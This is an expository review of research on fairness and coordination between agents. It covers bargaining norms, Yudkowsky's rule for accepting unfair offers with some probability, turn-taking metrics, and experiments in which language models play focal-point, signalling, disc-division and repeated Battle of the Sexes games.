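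The conflict is partly unavoidable. Suppose player 1's agent plays its part in an equilibrium at Bach, and player 2's agent plays its part in an equilibrium at Stravinsky. Player 1 can't average more than 2, because the best reply to player 2's policy is to play Stravinsky too. Likewise, player 2 can't average more than 1. Two flexible agents do better, averaging 3 and 1.5, but they are not in equilibrium, because either principal could gain by making its agent insist on its preferred outcome.

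Agents can also do much worse than this limit. For example, an agent might respond to a single departure from its norm by punishing its partner for the rest of the game. It can cooperate perfectly with a partner that shares its norm, but it and an equally strict agent with a different norm will punish each other indefinitely.

Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents could resolve their disagreements by discussing the principles behind different bargaining solutions. The agents in their paper switch norms by a fixed procedure and choose from a list that a person wrote. These agents also know each other's rewards, whereas real principals may have reasons to hide or misstate theirs.

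### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

An agent needs a way to compromise with partners that sincerely disagree about fairness without rewarding those that only pretend to. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one in a 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*.

His example is a prisoner's dilemma that lasts four rounds. Two agents get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. Suppose one agent demands to defect in one round while the other cooperates in all four. The demanding agent would then get 14 and the other 9. The other agent does better by accepting than by getting 8 from mutual defection, but an agent known to accept will keep receiving the same demand.

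Yudkowsky's principle is to accept less than a fair share only if the partner also gets less than its fair share. An agent that considers (12, 12) fair should refuse (11, 13) but can accept (10, 11). The partner then can't benefit from exaggerating what it deserves, and both still do better than they would by always defecting.

*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a version that uses probabilities. A proposer offers a split of $10, and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6. If the responder accepts with probability just under 5/6, the proposer expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, which is less than it would get from an accepted even split.

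In Yudkowsky's suggested formula, the responder accepts an offer of *q* dollars, where *q* is less than 5, with probability (5/(10 − *q*))<sup>1.01</sup>. The exponent makes the proposer's expected gain fall slightly as the offer gets smaller. The last column shows how often people accepted the same offers in an experiment that Yudkowsky cites.

| Offer to responder | Formula accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects | People accepted |
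|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% |

People refused low offers much more often than they needed to in order to discourage them. A proposer would expect to earn $4.74 by offering $4 but only $3.15 by offering $3. Yudkowsky suggests that refusing more often might make sense if some responders are known to accept almost anything, since they tempt proposers to make low offers.

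### The cost of sincere disagreement

The rule loses money even when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. Suppose the proposer believes it deserves $6 because it did more of the work, while the responder believes in an equal split. The proposer offers $4, and the responder rejects the offer about one time in six, which loses them the whole $10. On average, the proposer gets about $5 and the responder about $3.33, less than the $6 and $4 they would get if the responder always accepted.

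If the proposer and the responder each sincerely believe they deserve $6 of the $10, the responder thinks the proposer should get only $4. The responder therefore accepts an offer of $6 for the proposer and $4 for itself with probability just under 4/6. Both get nothing about a third of the time, and on average the proposer gets about $4 and the responder about $2.67.

*Cooperative Oracles*, a post that formalises Yudkowsky's 2013 idea, gives an example in which both sides compromise at once. In a prisoner's dilemma where full cooperation pays 1 each and full defection pays 0, each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would pay it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each will accept less than 1.1, but only if the other's payoff falls below 0.8 by a tenth of that shortfall. The best outcome that satisfies both is for each to cooperate about 77% of the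 time, which pays each about 0.77, slightly less than the 0.8 either would have got by giving in.

In the concert game, a similar compromise would give each player at most what the other considers that player's fair share, which is 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Agents with fixed norms have the same limits. With a shared random signal, the players could reach these payoffs by both going to Bach a third of the time, both going to Stravinsky a third of the time and going to different concerts the rest of the time. Choosing a concert together by flipping a fair coin would give them 3 and 1.5, but they would have to agree that using the coin was fair.

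Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can always be Pareto-optimal while giving agents no incentive to lie about their preferences, so some waste may be necessary to keep agents honest. Yudkowsky devised his approach in response to this proof.

The rule also has to influence the proposer before it makes an offer. Once the proposer has offered $4, accepting for certain is worth more to the responder than accepting 83% of the time, so the responder must already be committed to sometimes refusing, and the proposer must know this. The 2013 post assumes that agents can read each other's code. If they can't, announcing the rule isn't binding, since an agent could announce it and then accept every offer.

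*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes trying the idea at work. The writer told a manager that an average performance rating would mean a 90% chance of staying with the company, received an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. One reader objected that the first party to commit still has the advantage. If a proposer has already fixed a low offer, announcing the rule can't change it, and refusing the offer only loses money.

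Yudkowsky proposes treating deliberately fixed demands like any others, because giving in to them encourages people to build stubborn agents. For example, if a responder's program rejects anything below $9, the proposer should offer $9 no more than 55% of the time, which keeps the responder's expected gain below $5. This deters developers from building such agents only if they expect those agents to meet proposers that follow the rule. The rule also requires a prior idea of what is fair.

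In repeated games, agents can adjust more gradually. Baumann proposes a form of tit-for-tat in which an agent roughly mirrors its partner's degree of cooperation. This can preserve some of the benefits of cooperation when agents can't achieve it fully.

### Equal totals without taking turns

*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can seem to share rewards fairly without having learned to coordinate. It uses the Honey-Jar Game, in which two or more agents repeatedly choose during each episode whether to move towards a jar or stay where they are. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If several but not all arrive together, each gets a small reward, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. The best fair pattern is for the agents to take turns.

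Groups of 2 to 10 agents learned through Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each action in each situation. Some agents saw only everyone's position, while others also remembered who had won the last episode.

To measure fairness, researchers often divide the lowest total reward by the highest, so that 1 means equal totals. In one test, three Q-learning agents that remembered the last winner scored 0.909. But agents that moved at random scored 0.969, because luck tends to even out over thousands of episodes. A high score therefore doesn't show that agents have learned to share.

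Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed measures that look at the order of wins. Their main one examines every run of *n* consecutive episodes, where *n* is the number of agents. If *Y* agents reach the jar in an episode, *f* different agents reach it during the run, and they make *τ* arrivals in total, the score for the run is

[Σ(*n* − *Y*) / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × (*f*/*τ*)².

The first part penalises simultaneous arrivals, and the second penalises repeated arrivals by the same agents. With three agents, the sequence A, B, C scores 1, while A, A, A scores 1/9. The table shows average scores for Q-learners that remembered the last winner.

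| Agents | Q-learners | Random play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.322 | 0.486 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.359 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.243 |
| 8 | 0.047 | 0.147 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.111 |

The two kinds of score can differ because totals don't reflect timing. Suppose A wins 100 times in a row, then B wins 100 times, then C does. Their totals are equal, so they score 1 on reward fairness, but their turn-taking score is about 0.12. Random play scores higher on turn-taking because it scatters the wins.

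Reward fairness can mislead in other ways. Researchers often leave out agents that earned nothing, because including them would reduce the score to zero however evenly the others shared. The score is then 1 even if A and B alternate and C never wins. Ties also give everyone involved the same reward, so agents that keep getting in each other's way can have similar totals.

Collisions seem to have been part of the problem. A second measure multiplies the number of episodes with a single winner by the number of different agents that reach the jar, then divides by *n*². With three agents, a run in which every episode has a single winner scores at least 0.33, even if the same agent always wins. The Q-learners averaged 0.20, so many of their episodes must have had no single winner.

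The Q-learners' turn-taking improved early in training, while they were still trying many random actions, then declined as their behaviour became fixed. An agent that gives way loses a reward now and gains only if others give way in later episodes, which is hard for a simple learner to discover. Every episode also began in the same way, so agents that saw only positions would repeat the same result once their behaviour was fixed. Agents that remembered the last winner could in principle still take turns.

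These results come from simple learners. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried a neural-network version with three agents. It did no better, but they leave open whether more advanced methods would. Their measure is stricter than fairness requires. If two agents win in the order A, B, B, A, A, B, B, A and so on, each wins once in every block of two episodes, but the turn-taking score is only about 0.63. How much timing matters depends on the resource. Two companies might be happy to balance their accounts at the end of the year, while two devices sharing a wireless channel may both need regular access.

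Chance can also determine which agent benefits from a learned convention. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), two agents had to pass each other without colliding. Their positions were symmetric, but the agent that happened to find its target first in training learned to go straight to it, while the other learned to step aside.

### Building a fairness rule into the learner

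Developers can train an agent to aim for a particular bargaining solution instead of leaving the outcome to chance. Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, trained an agent to sell a used car at the price that maximises the smaller of the two parties' gains. The seller won't accept less than $12,500 and the buyer won't pay more than $13,500, so the target is $13,000, where each gains $500.

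In training, the seller's reward is the smaller of the two sides' gains, but it becomes negative if the seller gets less than its fair share. Ignoring a small adjustment for what each side gets without a deal, a price of $13,000 gives the seller a reward of 500, $13,200 gives 300, and $12,800 gives −300. The seller therefore aims for an equal split but would rather get more than half than less. To choose an offer, it has a language model suggest five and uses a search to compare where they might lead.

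Shea and Yu found that their method produced more equal outcomes than several alternatives, and people judged that it negotiated better. A buyer can still exploit it, because the seller has to estimate the buyer's limit. A buyer who convinces the seller that the limit is $13,000 moves the apparent midpoint to $12,750. The seller also drops its price to $12,600 on its final turn to avoid losing the sale, so a buyer who knew this could wait and keep $900 of the $1,000 available.

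Other developers may choose a different target. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) aims for the Nash solution and warns that models trained to imitate past agreements also learn their power imbalances and biases. The two targets give the same price for the car if both parties care only about money and value each dollar equally, but they give different results in the concert game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes choosing between targets as "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser", so better training can't settle which one to use.

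Training can also introduce advantages that nobody chose for fairness. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that when agents negotiate by taking turns making offers, the result depends on how much each agent values future rewards, a setting that developers often choose for technical reasons. The agent that makes the first offer also has an advantage, which disappears only as the agents become very patient.

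*Fairness over Equality* (2026) points out that when agents' roles naturally bring different rewards, a penalty for inequality can punish agents that are cooperating fully, and can lead the agent with the lower reward to defect just to narrow the gap. The paper proposes comparing each agent's reward with the range of rewards available to that agent. Measured this way, the gap in the concert game is the same at both concerts, so the penalty no longer favours either.

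Explicit norms can help agents coordinate. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) compared two kinds of learner in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One was rewarded only for the task, while the other was also rewarded for being predictable, having compatible values and taking account of which side had the advantage. The second kind coordinated much better, but the pedestrian and the vehicle both learned from the same additional rewards.

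A harder test would pair agents trained for different norms in a game that also allows negotiation. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) introduces a variant of the board game Diplomacy that rewards players for disarming and could serve as the setting. On one simplified map, two players border the same neutral province, and either can take it peacefully. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal equilibria, and each player prefers the one where it gets the province.

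## Language models choosing without messages

The agents in these experiments learned only from their own games, so they had no data on what people find obvious. Language models learn from human writing before they play any game. Two models that have never played together might both associate Saturday night with going out, for example, and could use that association as a focal point.

The evidence on how well language models coordinate without messages is mixed. Aharon and colleagues found that models often match each other's choices at least as well as people do, but Hayler and colleagues found that leading models fail at very simple coordination games.

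### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models the multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 14 from each city. They kept the original instructions to pick, guess or coordinate, but made the partner another language model. Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orderings of the options.

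The coordination index is multiplied by the number of options so that questions with different numbers of options can be compared. On a question with five options, the score is about 1 if everyone answers at random and 5 if everyone agrees. A score of 2.5 on that question means that two randomly chosen answers match half the time.

The main analysis combined seven models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. When told to pick, the models as a group matched each other more often than people did. When told to guess or coordinate, they did about as well as people in Amsterdam and worse than people in Nottingham. The table shows average scores for people and for two model families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

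| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam: pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam: guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam: coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham: pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham: guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham: coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

In Nottingham, the Llama models on their own coordinated better than people, so people's lead there depends on which models are in the group.

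The models scored high when picking because they gave similar answers without trying to match anyone, so those scores don't show successful coordination. People scored close to 1 when picking because their tastes differ. Having a partner changed the models' scores much less than people's. In Nottingham, people scored 0.98 higher when coordinating than when picking, compared with 0.29 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen.

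The comparison also favours the models because each answered many times, while the human answers came from about 50 different people. If the three Llama models contributed equally, about a third of the pairs of answers used to calculate their score compare two answers from the same model.

### What stood out to the models

The two groups often noticed different things. The table gives examples from Nottingham.

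| Options | People guessing or matching a partner | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Split between two options |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Usually whichever came first |
| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often 1979, the only prime number |
| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing, a trophy | Money | Chocolate when coordinating, mixed when guessing |

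Aharon and colleagues attribute the models' weaker results in Nottingham to a preference for structurally central options, whereas people relied more on culture. In the examples, the models also often justified choosing the first option on the grounds that another language model would probably do the same. Two models following this rule would always match if they saw the options in the same order, but only about a third of the time if each of the three orderings put a different option first.

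OpenAI's GPT-oss models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and raising it brought no clear improvement. At the highest setting, the larger model often produced a complicated argument that ended by choosing the first option on the list. When told to think like someone from Nottingham, it often chose 1978 because the local football club, Nottingham Forest, had won the league that year. That is a good reason to associate 1978 with Nottingham, but most people trying to predict each other chose 2000.

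The researchers then tried three additions to the prompt. They told the model to choose as a person from Amsterdam or Nottingham would, recommended the option most unlike the others, or listed the four cues that Kraus and colleagues had identified. The table shows scores under the instruction to coordinate.

| Prompt | Amsterdam: Llama | Amsterdam: Qwen | Nottingham: Llama | Nottingham: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
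| No addition | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Local culture | 2.59 | 2.80 | 2.66 | 2.31 |
| Most distinctive option | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.29 | 1.69 |
| Four cues | 2.17 | 2.08 | 2.05 | 1.77 |

Only the culture prompt helped both families in both cities. On the question about days and times, it led the models to choose Saturday night almost every time, for a score of 4.74 out of 5. Besides mentioning culture, the prompt said that the partner was a person and told the model to choose something they would both like, so any of these changes could have helped.

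These scores measure how well models match each other, not how well they match people. On the question about Florida and Ontario, prompting the models to be distinctive led them to choose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. They then matched each other about as often as people did when coordinating, but a model that chooses Ontario fails to coordinate with a person who chooses Florida.

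Aharon and colleagues tested this more directly by mixing people's answers with those of the larger GPT-oss model. With no addition to the prompt, the mixed groups scored 0.87 lower than groups made up only of people when coordinating in Nottingham, and 0.54 lower in Amsterdam. The culture prompt narrowed these gaps to 0.49 and 0.09.

### A signal with two possible meanings

Every option in these questions has a meaning that could make it stand out. Hayler and colleagues studied what happens when no such cue favours one convention, using a game called Cat and Dog. Both players receive the same reward. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to guess which it is. Alice has four choices:

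- end the game, for a reward of 1
- remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal, at a cost of 5
- turn on a light on Bob's side, for free
- leave the light off, for free

If the game continues, Bob can either decline to guess, which earns 0.5, or guess, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. If Alice removes the wall, Bob guesses correctly and they get 10 − 5 = 5.

Alice and Bob would earn more with a code, because they would get 10 every time if both understood that the light means "cat". But it could just as well mean "dog", and they can't agree on a meaning beforehand. If Bob has probability *q* of reading the signal as Alice intended, signalling is worth 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 20*q* − 10, on average. This is more than the 5 from removing the wall only if *q* is above 3/4. If both meanings are equally likely, *q* is 1/2 and signalling is worth 0 on average, so Alice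 should pay to remove the wall.

The models often signalled instead. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro was Alice and GPT-5.2 was Bob. Gemini acknowledged in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better, but chose to have the light mean "cat" because turning it on is an action and "cat" is the first option. GPT-5.2 called it natural for the light to mean "dog", because a light is an active warning, and did not consider declining to guess.

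Gemini could at least coordinate with itself, because it used the same code every time. Other models weren't consistent. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so Bob couldn't learn anything from it. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, solved the problem by removing the wall as Alice and declining to guess as Bob if the wall was still there.

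Changing the wording also changed how the models played, even though the payoffs stayed the same. The GPT models removed the wall more often when the light could be red or blue instead of on or off, and translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end it at once.

### Playing with a copy

An agent that knows its partner is a copy of itself has a better reason to signal. If it always finds the same code natural, its copy should too, and together they can earn 10. Hayler and colleagues therefore told the models that an identical instance was playing the other role.

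GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned on the light for both animals. Even a copy that knows this can't tell from that signal whether the animal is a cat or a dog. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B also became less reliable, removing the wall about half the time when they saw a dog, down from more than 95%.

So the models responded to the information about their partner, but they lacked the consistent code that would have made signalling worthwhile. This matters for companies that deploy many copies of one model, because the copies may have incompatible habits when they take different roles.

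### Newer models and more reasoning

Hayler and colleagues later tested three newer models as Alice, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The table shows how often each removed the wall.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning made a large difference to Claude Opus 5 and some difference to Grok 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always signalled, while the older GPT-5.2 usually removed the wall. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, did worse with more reasoning. Its average score when paired with itself fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it more often imagined a shared convention and assumed its partner would follow it.

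Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on what it leads a model to notice. An argument for one code is useful only if the partner will find the same argument. A model that also looks for an argument for the other code is more likely to detect that the signal is ambiguous.

### When cues compete

Some AI systems write a program to act for them instead of choosing each move. Hayler and colleagues tested this by asking models to write programs for both roles in a game, then pairing programs from different models.

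The programs sometimes coordinated very well by using a shared cue. In one game, each of two players holds card 1 or card 2. The first player plays A, B or C, and the second sees this before responding. The players can safely get 8 if the first plays B. They can get 10 if the first uses A and C to signal which card they hold, but either letter could stand for either card. Most of the programs treated A as 1 and C as 2, following alphabetical order, and programs from different models averaged 9.53 when paired. Other-Play ignores labels, so it would have chosen the safe 8.

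Order is less helpful when players can apply it in several ways. In another game, the players needed a code that matched a square and a circle with the colours blue and red. Grok 4.1 Fast's program used the order in the instructions and paired the square with blue. Gemini 3 Pro's used alphabetical order and paired the circle with blue. Both rules are sensible, but a player using one would read every signal from a player using the other backwards. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

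In a variant of the lever game, one lever has a payoff of 1.01, slightly more than any other, and a big red arrow points to a different lever. Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the one with the highest payoff. Either choice would have worked if both players had made it. Adding an obvious cue can therefore make coordination harder if the game already has one that favors a different choice.

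The same problem appears in a game that resembles the standoffs between driverless cars. Two agents approach each other in a tunnel with a section wide enough for only one. Claude Opus 4.5's program makes the agent heading right give way, while GPT-5.2's lets that agent go first. If Claude's agent is heading right and GPT's is heading left, both wait. If they swap directions, both try to enter and neither can move.

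### Written principles

Developers could reduce these failures by agreeing on general principles and adding them to their agents' prompts. Hayler and colleagues call such a text a coordination-friendly definition. It serves the same purpose as a shared learning rule like Other-Play but doesn't require retraining the models.

Their first version told agents to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. To find out whether a convention is arbitrary, the agent asks whether an equivalent one could replace it, or whether two players in the same position could swap roles. In Cat and Dog, the light could mean either animal, so the agent should remove the wall.

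In a test with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, every pairing scored exactly 5 with these principles. Without them, the average across pairings was about 3.3. Giving the models examples of successful coordination in other games raised it to only about 4.3. Each pairing played only five games, so the difference between 3.3 and 4.3 could be due to chance.

The principles were less successful elsewhere. The table shows results for pairs of the same model in three games. In the signalling game, the players have ten rounds to develop a code, and can get a total of 50 by paying to reveal the answer every time. In the bridge game, two players try to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. They lose 1,000 if it collapses, and 1 for each turn they take.

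| Game and model | Failures without principles | Failures with principles | Average score without | Average score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog: Grok 4.1 Fast | 53% | 0% | −0.75 | 5.00 |
| Cat and Dog: GPT-5.2 | 9% | 0% | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Ten-round signalling: Grok 4.1 Fast | 4% | 0% | 95.8 | 50.0 |
| Ten-round signalling: GPT-5.2 | 16% | 0% | 82.7 | 50.0 |
| Bridge: Grok 4.1 Fast | 14% | 30% | −149.7 | −15.9 |
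| Bridge: GPT-5.2 | 10% | 10% | −13.0 | −13.7 |

In the signalling game, the principles eliminated failures, but the players lost much of their reward because they gave up points to reveal the answer in every round instead of working out a code. The failure rate doesn't reflect this loss because only games scoring 49.5 or less, just below what the safe strategy earns, count as failures.

In the bridge game, one agent has to go first, but the choice of which one is arbitrary. The principles made some agents wait indefinitely for each other. Grok failed more often but lost far less on average, because the loss from waiting is much smaller than the loss from a collapse.

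The principles can also make agents ignore a cue they share. In the game with cards and letters, programs from different models averaged 9.53 without the principles and 7.10 with them, less than the safe option's payoff. In the lever game, by contrast, the principles led the programs to choose the highest payoff consistently, although the principles include no instruction to prefer payoffs to arrows.

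Hayler and colleagues also had a language model write and revise principles, keeping those that scored well in Cat and Dog and the bridge game. The result was a one-sentence instruction to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations and avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. It worked better than the handwritten version for Grok 4.1 Fast, whose programs the researchers had used to develop it, but brought only modest gains when programs from different models played together. Neither improved the models' scores in a small version of Hanabi.

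### Familiar cues and missing ones

The two studies reward different skills, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, a player who doesn't match gets nothing and no option is safe, so the best policy is always to choose whatever seems most likely to match. In Cat and Dog, that policy leads players to use a code when they should pay to avoid needing one. A model that is good at finding familiar cues can still fail to recognise when no shared cue exists.

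They also set different standards for success. On a question with five options, matching half the time is well above the 20% expected by chance. In Cat and Dog, being understood half the time earns nothing on average, and signalling is worthwhile only if the signal is understood more than 75% of the time.

This explanation fits an earlier benchmark, *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models in four cooperative games. The models coped well with unfamiliar partners, unlike reinforcement learners. They did best when the right action depended mainly on the state of the game, and had more trouble when they had to consider what a partner believed or intended. Hayler and colleagues suggest that weak reasoning about partners also contributes to the failures in Cat and Dog, but they can't separate it from a failure to notice that there is no shared convention.

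### Shared training or reasoning about a partner?

Two models might give the same answer because each predicts the other's choice, or because their training was similar. A forum user ran an informal test in 2025 with five reasoning models from different companies: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each received 75 short prompts, such as "A capital in Europe", and earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer.

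On average, two models gave the same answer about 43% of the time. GPT-5 did best, matching an average of 1.84 of the other four models per prompt, while the others matched between 1.64 and 1.71. The models did well on concrete prompts, such as naming a capital, for which they chose Paris. They also all answered "pond" when asked for a minor lake, but they didn't all agree on an island or a moon.

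These results are impressive for questions with so many possible answers, and each company had only one model in the test, so the matches can't come from a model repeating itself. But they could come from shared training data, since companies train their models on much of the same text. "Paris" might be a model's most likely answer even if it had no partner. The test can't rule this out because it didn't include the same prompts without the instruction to match.

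The Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments compared picking, which involves no partner, with coordinating. In Nottingham, the Llama models scored 1.21 above chance when picking and 1.50 above chance when coordinating, so about 80% of their above-chance matching occurred without a partner. The figure was about 87% for the Qwen models but only 17% for people. On the question about prizes, the models matched slightly more often when picking than when coordinating. Most of the models' matching thus seems to come from shared habits, though these results don't show how much is due to shared training data and how much to individual models repeating themselves.

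Shared training can still be a sound basis for coordination. People also rely on common experience, as Schelling's respondents in New Haven did when they chose Grand Central Station. But agents that coordinate through habit may stop coordinating if their developers train them on different data, and they may not notice that a partner's habits differ from their own.

A better test would give models from different companies the same questions with and without a partner, and vary who the partner is. A model that reasons about its partner should answer differently depending on whether that partner is a child, an American or a copy of itself. It should also choose a safe option, if there is one, when it can't predict its partner's answer.

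### Dividing discs with a person

None of these games tests fairness, because two players who coordinate always get the same reward. The only test in these studies that does is a version of the bargaining table, in which players compete for discs on a board. Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer (2020), in *Using a Stochastic Agent Model to Optimize Performance*, collected the human choices that Aharon and colleagues later used to test language models.

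The rules differ from those in Isoni and colleagues' experiments. A nine-by-nine board holds a blue square for one player, an orange square for the other, and several discs worth different numbers of points. Without talking, each player assigns every disc to one of the two squares. If they assign a disc to the same square, the player who owns that square gets the points. If they disagree, each player loses 20% of the disc's value. A disc worth 5 has the following payoffs:

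| | Orange assigns it to blue | Orange assigns it to orange |
|---|---|---|
| Blue assigns it to blue | 5, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Blue assigns it to orange | −1, −1 | 0, 5 |

Both ways of agreeing are equilibria, and each player prefers a different one, as in Bach or Stravinsky. With *k* discs, each player can assign them in 2<sup>*k*</sup> ways, so there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> × 2<sup>*k*</sup> = 4<sup>*k*</sup> joint strategies, not 2<sup>*k*+1</sup> as Aharon and colleagues state. With five discs, there are 1,024 joint strategies, and the 32 in which the players agree about every disc are pure equilibria.

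A natural focal point is to assign each disc to the nearer square. On one board, the blue square is in row 6, column 2 and the other square is in row 6, column 9. Two discs worth 3 each are closer to the blue square, and three discs worth 3, 1 and 2 are closer to the other. Each player gets 6 if both follow this rule, but loses 2.4 if both claim every disc.

A selfish player has a strong incentive to claim too much. If the other player will leave you a disc worth *v* with probability *p*, claiming it has an expected value of *pv* − 0.2(1 − *p*)*v*, and giving it up has an expected value of −0.2*pv*. Claiming is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/7, or about 14%.

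The next table shows average totals over ten boards, mostly with a person as the orange player. The blue player is another person, one of three simple programs, or a GPT-oss model. The adaptive program estimates how likely the person is to follow the nearest-square rule, based on the board and a test of the person's attitude to sharing. It follows the rule more often when that likelihood is higher, and otherwise claims everything.

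| Blue and orange | Blue gets | Orange gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Program that claims everything and person | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Adaptive program and person | 36.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 |
| Nearest-square program and person | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| GPT-oss and person | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Two programs that claim everything | −20.8 | −20.8 | −41.6 |
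| Two nearest-square programs | 52 | 52 | 104 |

Replacing the blue player with GPT-oss raised both players' payoffs, but a program that simply followed the nearest-square rule raised them more.

The blue player earned the most against people by claiming everything. The payoffs imply that people left the program about 47% of the points, far more than the 14% needed to make claiming everything worthwhile. Mizrahi and colleagues judged their programs only by the points the programs earned, so the program that claimed everything looks like a success, although it left the person with a negative score.

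GPT-oss didn't exploit people in this way. Even when the prompt told the larger version to maximise its own payoff, the person averaged at least 30.2 points and the model no more than 29.1, although it could have earned 37.5 by claiming everything. The scores don't show whether the model was cooperating or missed the opportunity.

The model's size mostly affected its human partner's score. With no special instructions, the smaller and larger versions each earned about 28.5 points, but the person averaged 18.8 points with the smaller version and 32.0 with the larger one. A developer who measured only the model's score would miss this difference.

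The nearest-square rule gives each player 52 points over the ten boards, but only because Mizrahi and colleagues designed the set that way. It favors each player on four boards and splits the points equally on the other two. The rule isn't fair in itself. Moving one of the discs worth 3 on the example board from column 7 to column 3 would put it closer to blue, and the rule would then give blue 9 points and the other player 3.

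GPT-oss and its human partners also ended with fairly similar totals, about 31.3 and 29.7 points respectively when averaged over both roles. Since the boards were balanced, these totals don't show whether the model would share equally when the layout gives one side an advantage. Researchers could test this by using boards that all favour the same player and checking whether the model still follows the nearest-square rule, both when it gains from the rule and when it loses.

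## Language models that repeat, talk and bargain

The GPT-oss models that divided discs with people made one choice per board without communicating. Agents that meet the same partner again can react to what the partner did and even out an unequal result over time. If they can also send messages or make offers, they can propose a fair arrangement instead of hoping that the partner thinks of it too. Language models have had each of these opportunities in experiments, but have used them unevenly.

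### Learning to take turns

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes, the older name for Bach or Stravinsky. When both players choose the same option, the one who prefers it receives 10 points and the other receives 7. People who play such games repeatedly often take turns, so the researchers also wrote a program that alternates between the two options, starting with the one its partner prefers.

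GPT-4, which is now several generations old, chose its favourite in all ten rounds against this program and so matched it in only five. It did the same when the researchers changed the option labels, the units of payment and the story around the game. When they changed the payoffs to make the other option its favourite, it chose that option every time.

Taking turns should be easy to keep up once it starts. Each round's agreed option is itself a Nash equilibrium, so a player who breaks the rota loses points immediately, even in the last round. GPT-4 also predicted the pattern correctly but didn't act on its predictions. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next choice, it was right from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it only watched the game.

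The researchers then told GPT-4 to predict its partner's choice before making its own. The table compares the results with perfect turn-taking. The points are calculated from how often the players matched and how often player 1 chose its favourite.

| Player 1 and player 2 | Rounds matched | Player 1's points | Player 2's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the alternating program | 50% | 50 | 35 |
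| Prompted GPT-4 and the alternating program | 80% | 71 | 65 |
| Two prompted copies of GPT-4 | 100% | 100 | 70 |
| Perfect turn-taking | 100% | 85 | 85 |

Two prompted copies of GPT-4 chose the same option in every round, but it was always player 1's favourite. The prompt helped GPT-4 adapt to its partner but did not make it look for an equal arrangement. With the prompt, it took turns with a program that took turns, and it gave way to a program that always chose its own favourite in nine rounds out of ten, compared with six without the prompt. All the reported rates are multiples of 10%, as they would be if each pairing played a single game, so small differences between them mean little.

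Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4, with or without the prompt. People matched the prompted version more often, earned more points with it, and were more likely to think it was human.

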